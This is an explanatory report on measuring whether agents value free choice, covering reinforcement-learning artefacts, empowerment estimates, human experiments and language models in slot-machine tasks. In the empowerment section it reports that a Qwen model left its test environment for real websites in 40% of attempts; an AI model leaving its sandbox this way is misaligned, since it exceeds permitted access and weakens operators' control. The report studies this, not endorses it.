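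Here every agent takes the free-choice side in two thirds of its choices, whereas under maximization bias two thirds of agents prefer that side. If the experimenter switches off the randomness after training, as is common, every agent will take the free-choice side every time.

Changing the scale of the rewards also distinguishes maximization bias from an entropy bonus. If all rewards become ten times larger, so do the errors in the estimates, and the most reward an agent with maximization bias will give up for a choice rises from 0.11 to 1.1. For an agent with an entropy bonus, this amount stays at 0.14 unless the experimenter also changes α.

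This agent values options for themselves in one sense, because its objective contains a term that rewards random action, whether or not the actions lead to different results. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three actions, two of which lead to the same state. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its actions takes each a third of the time, so it visits that state twice as often as the other one. Two levers connected to the same feeder would attract it in the same way. Valuing options in this sense is probably not what people mean when they ask whether an agent wants a choice.

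### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A related training method penalizes the agent for departing from a *reference policy*, a fixed set of action probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) gives the value of a state under this kind of objective. With a penalty of weight β, it is

*V* = β ln Σ π₀(*a*) e^(*Q*(*a*)/β)

where π₀(*a*) is the reference policy's probability of action *a*. If every action pays *r*, the exponential is the same for each of them and comes out of the sum:

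*V* = β ln (e^(*r*/β) × Σ π₀(*a*)) = *r*

The last step works because the reference probabilities add up to 1. The stage is therefore worth *r* however many levers it has, which removes the free-choice bonus.

This is consistent with the familiar result, also stated in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, that a uniform reference policy gives the usual entropy objective "up to a constant". The constant is ln *n* at each step, where *n* is the number of available actions. It makes no difference when every state has the same number of actions, but a free-choice experiment compares states with different numbers of actions, and the resulting differences in ln *n* account for the whole effect.

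The penalty preserves any preference the reference policy already had. When both options give equal reward, the trained agent takes the free-choice option exactly as often as the reference policy does. If that is 60% of the time and β is 0.1, the agent becomes indifferent when the free-choice option's reward is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.04 lower than the other option's.

Developers often use such a penalty when they train language models on ratings or rewards. The reference policy is usually the model before that stage of training. If the trained model prefers free choice at equal reward, the penalty didn't create the preference by counting actions. The preference could have come from the earlier model, and so perhaps from human writing, or from the ratings or rewards. Running the same test on the earlier model would help distinguish these sources.

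This reasoning doesn't cover language models trained with an added entropy bonus. A language model picks from the same vocabulary at every step, so the bonus wouldn't depend directly on the number of levers. But it would still favour a stage where three replies are equally good over one where only one reply is good.

### Agents that seek options by design

Some researchers build agents that seek options on purpose. The most common measure they use is *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for a state *s* as

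*Emp*(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the action tells us about the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. Mutual information is the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can reach many different states and can predict which state each action leads to.

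Two levers with reliably different results give log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, and a single lever gives none. If each lever brings its own result 90% of the time and the other lever's result otherwise, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If each lever gives a reward at random half the time and nothing else depends on which one the agent presses, the agent has choice without control, and its empowerment is zero. In an example from *Active Inference* (2026), an agent has three actions but can distinguish only two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

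An agent may also fail to use the influence it has. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most control the agent could have, from effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually chooses among its actions. An agent that always presses the left of two levers has 1 bit of potential empowerment but zero effective empowerment.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment from records of what language models did in text environments. They trained a neural network to estimate how much knowing the agent's action improves predictions of a later observation. In two simple games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, their estimates correlated with the calculated values at between 0.80 and 0.94. When they stopped asking a model to reason before acting,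 its empowerment in a grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

In another test, the model had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation.)

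These figures measure how much influence an agent has, not how much it wants. GPT-4o had to log in to do its task, so logging in doesn't show that it wanted more influence. The estimates can also be high for reasons unrelated to skill. A Qwen model did poorly on Reddit tasks but still had a fairly high empowerment estimate, because it left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts. In a free-choice experiment, the method could help check that the free-choice stage gives a language model more control, but the model's choices would have to show whether it prefers that stage.

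*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes another kind of agent, which has no ordinary reward and tries to make its future paths through actions and states as varied as possible. When two rooms have the same transitions between states, it prefers the room with more available actions. It avoids states that it can never leave, because nothing varied can happen there. It will give up a room with more options for one with reliable food, since running out of food would end its path.

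*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that separate weights control how much the variety of actions and the variety of states count. If the variety of states counts, the agent also favours unpredictable surroundings, so it could prefer a forced-choice stage where the apparatus picks a lever at random to a free-choice stage where each lever does what the agent expects. An agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the free-choice stage.

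### Calibration agents

These agents are useful for checking a free-choice test before applying it to an agent whose values are unknown. A *calibration agent* is built so that researchers know in advance how it values options. The simplest is an exact planner, a program that receives the full rules of the task and calculates the best action. It has no noisy estimates and no entropy bonus, so its price of choice is 0, like that of the optimal agent described earlier.

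A second planner can receive the same rules plus an extra reward of, say, 0.1 for each bit of potential empowerment in the states it visits. Two distinguishable levers on the free-choice side provide one bit, so the most reward this planner will give up for free choice is exactly 0.1. Psychologists fit a similar constant, a free-choice bonus, to people's decisions, but here the experimenter knows the true value. A test that doesn't estimate this maximum as 0 for the first planner and 0.1 for the second needs fixing.

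The test should also identify learners that favour choice for reasons other than valuing it. One way is to put two levers on each side, with a lamp above each lever. On the free-choice side, pressing a lever lights the lamp above it. On the forced-choice side, the apparatus selects the lamp in advance, regardless of which lever the agent presses. A learning agent then has two actions and two estimates on each side, but it controls which lamp lights only on the free-choice side.

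| Agent | Two levers against one, at equal pay | Apparent price of choice | Two levers on both sides, control on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | Indifferent | 0 | Indifferent |
| Q-learning, 25 noisy trials per lever | About 2/3 of agents prefer free choice | 0.11 | Preference disappears |
| Double Q-learning, same trials | Agents split about evenly | 0 | Agents split about evenly |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.2 | Free choice in 2/3 of trials | 0.14 | Preference disappears |
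| Reference penalty, neutral reference policy | Free choice in half of trials | 0 | Free choice in half of trials |
| Exact planner with 0.1 per bit of empowerment | Always prefers free choice | 0.1 | Preference remains |

The figures assume no discounting and, for Q-learning, equal practice on every lever.

The open and locked buttons adapted from Catania and Sagvolden have the same advantage if pressing a locked button counts as pressing an open one, because the agent then has four working actions on each side. If the program instead removes locked buttons from the permitted actions, as is common, the agent has three actions on one side and one on the other. Both artefacts then return, and choice appears to be worth about 0.17 to the agent because of maximization bias and about 0.22 because of the entropy bonus.

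Calibrating the test with software planners doesn't show whether a language model has understood its instructions. An experimenter could check this by calibrating with the language model itself, telling some copies that each chance to choose is worth 5 points to them and others that only the points they earn matter. If the test can't recover the 5 points from the first group, its result for a model with no such instruction would be weak evidence of whether that model values choice.

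## People giving up reward in order to choose

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) is the most complete attempt to estimate people's free-choice bonus. Munuera and colleagues tested 94 people in three experiments.

Each test trial began with a choice between two coloured squares. One led to a pair of fractal images, and the person could select either. The other also led to a pair of images, but the computer marked one of them and only the key for that image worked. People who won saw a large green euro sign. Everyone had first practised with both squares equally often, without choosing between them, and knew that the chances of winning would be the same in the test as in practice.

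### Choosing when it could only lose

In the first experiment, most of the 58 people did three blocks of trials. In one, every image gave a reward half the time. In another, the forced image and the better free image gave a reward 75% of the time, and the other free image 25%. In the third, the forced image and one free image always gave a reward, and the other free image never did. At best, people could earn rewards as often on the free-choice side as on the forced-choice side, and choosing the worse free image made a reward less likely.

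People took the free-choice option in 64% of trials, and the figure hardly varied between the three kinds of block (65%, 62% and 66%). In the third kind, they won 98.9% of the time after choosing freely and 100% of the time after a forced choice, so they gave up about 1% of their reward by choosing freely.

The third kind of block is the most informative because several explanations fail there. People's preference for choosing was there from the start of the test and stayed level. If they had been choosing in order to learn about the images, it should have faded once they knew them. The preference did rise during the 50% block, perhaps because people were still sampling the images. Nearly everyone kept selecting the image that paid, so a taste for variety doesn't explain the preference well either.

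Two other explanations don't fit. The first is that people tend to value something more after choosing it, which would make the free-choice side look better. This happens when the alternatives are close, but here one image always gives a reward and the other never does. The second is maximization bias, which depends on noise in the reward estimates, and fixed rewards leave no noise after enough practice.

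The experiment can't remove people's lifelong habits, though. Being able to choose usually helps outside the laboratory, and Munuera and colleagues suggest that this may be why choice became rewarding.

### What the choice was worth

In the second experiment, 36 other people could get more reward by giving up the choice. The better free image always gave a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The forced image gave a reward 75%, 85% or 95% of the time, depending on the block. As that rate rose, the share of free choices fell from 68% to 49% and then to 39%.

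These shares make it possible to calculate the price of choice:

price of choice = *R*\* − *R*(free)

Here *R*(free) is the reward on the free-choice side, and *R*\* is the forced-choice reward at the point of indifference. Munuera and colleagues estimated *R*\* at 0.88. People were therefore willing to give up 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13 of a reward per trial in order to choose, or 17% of *R*(free).

When asked, people estimated the better free image's chance of reward at between 0.70 and 0.73 on average, slightly below the true value, so they weren't giving up reward because they overrated the free images. Even in the 95% block, 32 of the 36 people took the free-choice option at least once. This is weaker evidence of a lasting preference for choice than it may appear, because people who choose somewhat randomly will occasionally take an option they value less.

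A larger problem is that the green euro signs weren't worth money. Participants were told to win as many as possible, but their pay didn't depend directly on how many they collected. They received €40, which they understood to be €30 plus €10 for doing all the trials correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that a large enough payment for each win would eliminate the preference in most people.

### A bonus and a pessimistic forecast

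To explain why people differed, Munuera and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices. The models resemble Q-learning, with two additions. The first is a free-choice bonus, ρ, which the model adds to whatever reward follows an action on the free-choice side. The second is a forecast that mixes the best and worst actions available, instead of using the best alone:

β × (value of the best action) + (1 − β) × (value of the worst action)

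With β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. With a lower β, the person acts as if they might end up with the worse image, even if they never select it.

These two additions pull in opposite directions. Suppose the forced image and the better free image pay with probability *P*, and the worse free image pays with probability 1 − *P*, as in the first experiment. Once the model has learned these values, the forced-choice stage is worth *P*, and the free-choice stage is worth β*P* + (1 − β)(1 − *P*) + ρ. The model therefore prefers to choose when

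ρ > (1 − β)(2*P* − 1)

For a person with ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.85, the right-hand side is 0 when *P* is 0.5, 0.075 when it is 0.75, and 0.15 when it is 1. This person would seek choice in the first two blocks and avoid it in the third. The pessimistic term is zero when the images are equally good, so a test with equally good levers measures only the bonus.

The pessimistic model was the best fit for 16 of the 58 people in the first experiment (about 28%). Their preference for choice fell as the gap between the two free images grew, while everyone else's rose. The average preference stayed at about 64%, so it didn't show these opposite trends. Of the 41 people who preferred choice overall, 33 were best fitted by a model with a bonus, so optimism about picking the best image wasn't enough to explain the behaviour of these 33.

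*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a 2026 review, describes models of anxiety based on pessimistic forecasts, in which a person who expects to fail to avoid danger later starts avoiding situations far removed from it. An AI agent that forecasts this way could pass up a free choice between a good lever and a bad one, even if it had a large bonus for choosing. (In the review, a higher β means more pessimism, the reverse of its meaning in this report.)

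The bonus still only describes behaviour. It fitted the data better than a fixed preference for the free-choice square, which suggests that choosing changed the values people learned. But a person who learns more from wins than from losses after a free choice can produce nearly the same data, and Munuera and colleagues say that telling these two explanations apart would probably require a task designed to do so.

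### Choice without control

Before the second experiment, the same people had done a third one, in which every image had a 75% chance of giving a reward. Here the computer picked one of two images at random on the forced-choice side, so that side had at least as much variety as the free-choice side. People still took the free-choice option in 69% of trials, although it only let them control which image came up and didn't affect their chance of winning.

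The experimenters then weakened that control. On both sides, the computer swapped the selected image for the other one in 15% of trials in one block and 30% in another. At a 30% swap rate, a person's influence over the final image, using the measure of empowerment defined earlier, falls from 1 bit to about 0.12 bits. The preference for choosing fell by only 5.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With 36 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but people don't seem to have valued choosing in proportion to their influence over the image.

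Swaps did affect behaviour in other ways. The more common they were, the less likely people were to return to the free-choice side after a forced trial. On the free-choice side, people usually stayed with an image after it won and were more likely to switch if it hadn't. After a swap, they tended to repeat their selection whether or not they had won. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people learned only from results they had caused.

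Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, removed control completely in some conditions by giving two actions the same distribution of outcomes. They measured control by how far the distributions differ. For two actions with outcome probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, and *M* the average of the two, the *instrumental divergence* is

*D* = ½ Σ *P*₁(*o*) log₂(*P*₁(*o*)/*M*(*o*)) + ½ Σ *P*₂(*o*) log₂(*P*₂(*o*)/*M*(*o*))

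where the sums run over the possible outcomes *o*. This is the mutual information between action and outcome for an agent that takes each action half the time. If one slot machine gives blue, green and red tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7, then *D* is 0.7 bits. If both machines have the same probabilities, *D* is 0, however freely the player may choose between them.

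In the first experiment, 24 students picked a "room" with two machines and then had to gamble there for six trials. They preferred rooms with high divergence to rooms with none, even when both paid the same on average. A second experiment, with 24 other students, labeled each room "self-play", where the student chose the machine, or "auto-play", where the computer alternated between the two. Students no longer preferred high divergence when it came with auto-play, although the tokens were just as varied. Their preference for self-play was also weaker when neither room had divergence than when both had high divergence.

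But control was useful in these games. The money value of each colour changed every few rounds, and players learned the new values only after committing to a room. A player who could switch between blue and red could then profit from whichever was worth more. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have shrunk or vanished if the values had been fixed.

*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) tested that instrumental explanation with 120 people. One model treated divergence as a reward in itself. Another calculated how much a player could earn by picking the better machine each time, across possible values for each colour from −$3 to $3. This planning model fitted people's choices better, and simulated players who used it earned more. People were especially drawn to extra divergence when it let them avoid one colour entirely,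 which is valuable if that colour might cost them money.

Liljeholm concludes that people use control for planning and do not find it rewarding in itself. This conclusion applies only to divergence. Every model compared also included a separate bonus for self-play, so the results do not rule out that people value choosing itself.

Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, compared the two possible bonuses. Their models add one of the following to the money a person expects from a room:

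- choice model: γ*F*
- control model: γ*FD*

*F* is 1 for a room with free choice and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the bonus. Under the choice model, a person gives up the same amount of reward for any free choice. Under the control model, the amount increases with divergence and is zero if the machines are identical.

All 133 participants were current or past users of drugs or alcohol. Among stimulant users who had abstained for at least three months, the control model fitted best, scoring 63.8 against 66.8 for the choice model and 67.8 for money alone (lower is better). Among those who had used stimulants within the past month, the three models scored within half a point of each other. All these fits are poor, since treating each person's 48 room choices as coin tosses would give a score of 66.5. The formulas are useful for designing a test, but the data are weak evidence about which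 bonus people have.

### Paying to choose between equally good lotteries

None of these experiments checked that each person was truly indifferent between the things on offer. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, did so before asking anyone to pay. They define the instrumental benefit of choosing as

*B* = max *V*(*x*) − Σ π(*x*)*V*(*x*)

where *V*(*x*) is how much the person values alternative *x*, and π(*x*) is the probability that someone else would pick it for them. If all the alternatives are worth the same to the person, *B* is zero whatever the other chooser does.

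Lottery A had a 25% chance of paying 600 points and a 75% chance of paying 1,600. Lottery B had equal chances of paying 600 points or a larger prize. Over ten decisions, a program adjusted B's larger prize until the person seemed equally happy with A and B. In each of the next ten decisions, the person could choose a lottery at a stated price or let another participant choose for free. Some prices were negative, so the person received a bonus for choosing. The other participant received a fixed payment and had no stake in the result.

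Among 1,422 people online, 53.8% would pay to choose, offering 184 points on average, and 27.1% would pay to avoid choosing, offering an average of 119. The other 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Counting offers to avoid choosing as negative, the average price across everyone was 67 points, or 5% of the lottery's expected value, and the median was 12 points.

The main worry is that the program may not have found the exact point of indifference. But those who ended up choosing for themselves took A 49.3% of the time, about what we would expect if they didn't care which they got. For the half of the sample whose decisions were most consistent, Freundt and colleagues calculated that any leftover benefit of choosing was below 1% of the lottery's value, yet those people would still pay 5.6% on average to choose.

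In a further experiment with 195 people, the alternative to choosing was a coin toss instead of another person's decision, and the average amount people would give up to choose fell sharply, to 33 points. Among the most consistent people it was 15 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Much of what people would give up in the original experiment may therefore reflect a dislike of having another person decide. Some people may also like or dislike randomness, and this experiment can't separate that from a taste for choosing.

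The amount of reward people gave up to choose had almost no relation to five questionnaire measures of autonomy and control. People can also say they prefer choosing because it earns them more. In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* (Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues, 2019), 93% of participants said they preferred trials in which they chose a card themselves. On forced trials, the computer copied the participant's own selection from three trials earlier, which was meant to equalize the winnings. But the median participant still won only about 62% as many points on forced trials as on free ones, so most had a good reason to prefer choosing.

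### Finding an agent's price

To find an AI agent's point of indifference, the experimenter changes the reward on one side in small steps, a procedure called *titration*. Some steps should offer more reward on the free-choice side, because an agent averse to choosing is indifferent only when that side offers more. If the agent chooses with some randomness, the experimenter can fit the rule given earlier for agents with a temperature, setting *d* = *c* − *x*, where *c* is the amount of reward the agent will give up in order to choose (negative if it is averse to choosing) and *x* is the extra reward on the forced-choice side. The three group averages from the second experiment by Munuera and colleagues (68%, 49% and 39% at *x* = 0, 0.1 and 0.2) give *c* ≈ 0.115, close to their own estimate of 0.13. If the agent always takes the option it values more, the experimenter can simply halve the range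 of possible values of *c* with each trial. Eleven trials will find *c* to within 0.001 if it lies between −1 and 1.

Such a search can give misleading results if the agent remembers earlier trials. If each free choice raises the next reward on the forced-choice side, an agent could pick the free-choice option just to raise that reward and then collect it. Presenting the forced-choice reward amounts in random order, or testing each one in a new run, removes this incentive.

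The measured price then needs comparing with the most that an instrumental strategy could justify. That limit is the benefit *B* from the lottery experiment, averaged over the situations the agent might meet:

| Situation | Highest justified price |
|---|---|
| All levers pay the same, and the agent knows it | 0 |
| Levers pay 1.0 and 0.8, and the apparatus picks at random on the forced-choice side | 0.10 |
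| Every lever's reward is a new random draw between 0 and 1, which the agent sees only after entering | 0.17 |
| One free lever pays 1 and the other 0, the forced lever pays 1, and the agent slips 1% of the time | −0.01 |

Uncertainty about rewards can justify giving up more reward in order to choose. Suppose one lever, available on both sides, gives a reward of 0.5, and a second lever, found only on the free-choice side, gives either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability. Trying the second lever gives the same reward on average as using the first, and half the time it reveals a gain of 0.5 on every later trial. With ten trials still to come, that information adds 2.5 to the expected total reward. On the last trial it adds nothing, so if the amount people give up to choose falls towards zero as the trials run out, that suggests they are exploring.

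An agent may also give up reward for a choice out of habit from its training. Two levers were worth 0.17 more than one in the world of random draws, so an agent trained there may keep giving up as much as 0.17 to have two levers after the rewards become equal. To test for this, the experimenter can train separate groups of agents in worlds with different values of *B*, then give them all the same test with equal rewards. If the amount of reward they give up tracks the value of *B* in training, it is probably a habit. If every group gives up the same amount, including one trained with *B* at zero, there must be another explanation, such as an entropy bonus or a preference for choosing.

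To separate choice from control, the experimenter can repeat the titration with levers that light different lamps and with levers that light the same lamp. The lamps must never have affected reward, in training or in the test, or the agent could be planning for changes in their value, as Liljeholm's gamblers did. An agent that values choosing should give up the same amount of reward in both versions, and one that values control should give up reward only when the lamps differ. A third version, in which the apparatus picks between levers with different lamps, tests whether the agent just prefers variety. The experimenter should report how much reward each agent gives up, since an average near zero could come from a population in which half would give up reward to choose and half would give it up to avoid choosing.

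## Language models in free-choice and forced-choice gambling tasks

An agent can also favour free choice because it learns differently from the outcomes of its own choices. If a win after a free choice raises its estimate of an option's value much more than a loss lowers it, the agent will overrate the options it picks. People seem to learn this way to some extent, and an early language model appeared to as well.

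*A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) describes a 2014 experiment by Cockburn and colleagues that replayed people's free choices as forced ones. People learned about six options by choosing between pairs. On other trials they saw pairs from a second set of six, with a mark on the option they had to take. These forced trials exactly repeated the person's own free choices, so each option in the second set had a partner in the first that should have seemed equally good. When people later chose between partners, they preferred the one from the free-choice set, but only if it had won more often than it lost.

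Cockburn and colleagues proposed that an unexpected reward teaches people more when it follows a free choice. Niv and colleagues point out that people may simply pay more attention when they have to earn a reward than when they are following instructions. They also consider random fluctuations in how good an option looks. People tend to pick an option when it happens to look good, which could inflate what they learn about it. But that should matter most for poor options, and the preference appeared only for good ones.

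Chambon and colleagues tested about a hundred people in four experiments where they could win or lose money. A summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), reports that people gave more weight to gains than to losses after free choices, and equal weight to both after imposed ones. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports the same pattern whether rewards were common or rare. Simulated agents with this bias also did better at the same tasks, so the bias may help with learning.

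### Claude 1.3 at the slot machines

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic language model, on tasks like these. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, listed the results of earlier visits, and asked which machine to play next. Each machine paid out either 25% or 75% of the time, and each run lasted 96 visits.

The researchers then fitted a simple learning model to the choices. It keeps an estimate *V* of what each machine pays and updates it after every reward *r*:

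*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The learning rate α is α⁺ when the reward is better than expected and α⁻ when it is worse. Over 50 runs, the best-fitting rates averaged 0.87 for α⁺ and 0.10 for α⁻. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an estimate of 0.5 would rise to about 0.94 after a win but fall only to 0.45 after a loss.

Claude chose for itself throughout that task. Another task, which it did 24 times, had blocks that mixed 40 free choices with 40 forced trials. On the forced trials, Claude read in the prompt that "someone else" had played a particular machine, along with the result. The fitted learning rates after free choices were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. A single learning rate fitted the forced trials better than two, so Claude seemed to learn equally from good and bad news on those trials.

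In the forced trials, though, someone else was playing, and the prompt said that the winnings wouldn't count towards Claude's total. In a free-choice experiment, the agent receives the reward in both free and forced trials. Claude may have learned evenly in the forced trials because it hadn't chosen, or because the points were someone else's.

The same researchers also used meta-reinforcement learning to train small neural networks from scratch on slot-machine problems. This method trains a network on many different problems until it can learn a new one from its recent history alone, with no further change to its weights. These networks were not trained on human writing, but their fitted learning rates showed the same contrast between free and forced trials, so Claude's pattern need not come from imitating people.

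### From uneven learning to a preference for choice

Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. On average, wins raise the estimate by *p*α⁺(1 − *V*) per play and losses lower it by (1 − *p*)α⁻*V*. The average estimate stops moving when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

*V* = *p*α⁺ / (*p*α⁺ + (1 − *p*)α⁻)

If the two rates are equal, this gives *V* = *p*, the correct value. But if α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.1, *V* for a machine that pays half the time settles at 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75.

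An agent that learns this way from its own choices, but evenly from forced ones, will value the forced-choice stage at 0.5 and the free-choice stage at 0.75, even if it always plays the same machine there. It will then give up 0.25 of a reward per trial to choose, about twice what people gave up in the experiment with fractal images. It does this because it overestimates the rewards in the free-choice stage, not because it prefers having a choice.

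The table shows where the estimate settles for two pairs of learning rates. The second pair comes from Claude's free choices in the mixed blocks.

| True chance of a reward | Estimate with rates 0.3 and 0.1 | Estimate with rates 0.35 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike maximization bias, the error from uneven learning can arise with a single lever and doesn't shrink with practice. It disappears when the reward is certain, so it can't fully explain the human results in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, where people still preferred to choose when the best free-choice image was always rewarded. A higher learning rate for wins could have contributed to that preference early on by bringing the image's estimated value up to 1 sooner, but the effect should fade.

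The formula also implies that people should overrate freely chosen options that usually lose, but Cockburn's participants didn't. Cockburn and colleagues used a more elaborate model, with separate pathways for learning to take an option and learning to avoid it.

Two-stage experiments add another complication, because the agent itself picks the forced-choice side. If it learns each side's value directly from the final reward and treats both sides as its own choice, it will overrate both equally and have no reason to prefer either. The bias produces a preference for free choice only if the agent learns differently when the apparatus picks the lever.

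### Are the learning rates real?

Researchers infer learning rates from choices, but different kinds of learner can make the same choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that an unbiased learner can look biased.

Godara's learner starts by treating every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Its estimate for a machine is then (wins + 1)/(plays + 2). Before the first play, the estimate is 1/2. A win raises it to 2/3 and a loss lowers it to 1/3, so either result moves the estimate by a third of the error, the gap between the estimate and the result. After *n* plays, the next result moves the estimate by 1/(*n* + 3) of the error, whether it is a win or a loss.

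When Godara fitted the usual model to this Bayesian learner's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher for good surprises than for bad ones. The model assumes constant learning rates, but the Bayesian learner's rate falls with every play, so the learner switches machines less and less. The model can match this drop in switching only by learning less from losses.

This objection is especially relevant to the agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning, because the researchers used them as stand-ins for an ideal Bayesian learner and concluded that uneven learning is rational in these tasks. Godara's result suggests that the agents may not have been learning unevenly. If so, their estimate for a machine that pays half the time would approach 0.5, and they would have no reason to give up reward for a choice. However, Godara's analysis concerns tasks where the learner always chooses,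 so it doesn't directly explain why the estimated learning rates were equal on forced trials.

A habit of repeating choices can also be mistaken for uneven learning. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated learners that had equal learning rates but tended to repeat their earlier choices whatever the results. They then fitted a model that allowed for both repetition and uneven learning, but the fits still wrongly showed uneven learning. In one common task, the error persisted until a simulated learner had done about 7,000 trials, whereas real experiments of this kind typically use 200 to 400.

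Vidal-Perez and colleagues also compared the results of ten published experiments with what repetition alone would produce. Five, including two of Chambon's four, still showed a significant difference between the two learning rates. The ten experiments taken together also showed a significant difference, averaging about 0.1. The bias in people therefore seems real, but smaller and less consistent than the original analyses suggested.

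Claude's difference was much larger, at 0.77 in the first task and 0.27 in the mixed one. But the models fitted to its choices had no term for repetition, and language models can be very repetitive in gambling tasks.

### Runs that stick to one side

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had the language models DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. Each planet had gold 25% of the time, so neither was the better choice. Each model did 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four settings for how random its output was. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

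On the first trial, the models almost always chose X. After that, they tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, the same planet received at least 80% of the choices in 97% of DeepSeek's runs, 95% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-4.1's. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. This did not reduce their expected reward, since the planets were equally good.

The overall averages don't show how much individual runs differed. At one setting, DeepSeek split its choices exactly evenly between the planets overall, but the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points. The maximum possible is 50, which would occur if half the runs chose only one planet and half chose only the other. The corresponding figure for people was 18.

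A very simple learner would behave this way if its estimates started at zero and it always chose the planet with the higher estimate. The first win raises that planet's estimate above zero. Later losses lower the estimate towards zero, but it never quite gets there, so the learner never switches to the other planet, whose estimate is still zero.

Wang and colleagues similarly attribute their results to slow learning and nearly deterministic choices. Their model uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises, so it accounts for stubbornness without uneven learning.

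The fitted model probably doesn't explain all of this repetition. Its parameter for how reliably a player chooses the better-looking planet was capped at 5, and the fits with equal payoffs reached that cap. If a win counts as 1, a player at the cap would choose a planet it values at 0.25 over one it values at 0 only 78% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with their planet 97% of the time even after a loss. Some extra tendency to repeat choices seems likely, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the model.

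It is also unclear why the models began with X. The example prompt names X first, so they may have preferred either the first option or the letter itself. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, varied the order of the options between runs in a similar task and noticed that language models, particularly GPT models, somewhat favoured whichever came first.

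### Counting runs instead of trials

These habits could easily be mistaken for a free-choice preference. If the free-choice option always came first in the prompt, a model might start there, win occasionally, and stay with it for the rest of the run. Most runs would then show a near-total preference for choosing, even though the opportunity to choose had no effect on the model's behavior. Swapping the order between runs would even out the average, but each run would still appear to show a strong preference for either free or forced choice.

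The experimenter therefore has to treat each run, rather than each trial, as one independent observation. At one setting, GPT-4.1 chose X in 55% of 20,000 trials. If the trials had been independent, this result would be 14 standard errors from an even split. But most choices within a run followed from the first few, so the standard error has to be calculated from the 200 runs. The standard deviation between runs was 40 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 40/√200 = 2.8 points. The result is then only 1.8 standard errors from an even split, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

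A run of 100 trials gave about as much information about the average preference as 1.5 independent choices. At that rate, detecting a preference of 52.5%, similar to that seen in pigeons, would take about 2,000 runs, or 200,000 trials, instead of the 3,100 independent choices calculated earlier.

Starting a new run for every choice, as suggested earlier, avoids most of this repetition. But if every new run contains the same record of past trials, all the runs share that record's accidents, such as an early win on the free-choice side. The experimenter therefore needs many different records, and should count records rather than runs. The first trials in Wang's experiment are an extreme case because the prompt was the same in every run. At the least random setting, 200 first choices of X are close to a single observation repeated 200 times.

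A language model may match people's average choices for a different reason. In one of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, the safe option always paid 0, and the risky one paid 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. People took the risky option 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and prompt layout. Both people and models seemed to underweight the rare loss.

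The models mostly based their choices on the last result. After a big loss they dropped the risky option for one round and then went back to it, while people reacted over many rounds. Taking whichever option had just paid better matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices across four tasks, and 67% of people's. These models saw what both options had paid each time, which may be why they switched much more readily than the space explorers. If a language model took the free-choice option as often as people did in the experiment with fractal images, that would be weak evidence that it did so for the same reason.

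Gemini's choices also depended on how the history was presented. In a task where one option never paid less than the other, it chose the better option 96% of the time when each prompt listed the full history and 67% of the time when the history was spread over a long chat.

### Being told that one is free to choose

In all these tasks, the model's answer determined which machine or planet it played. Merely mentioning a free choice sometimes changes a model's behaviour.

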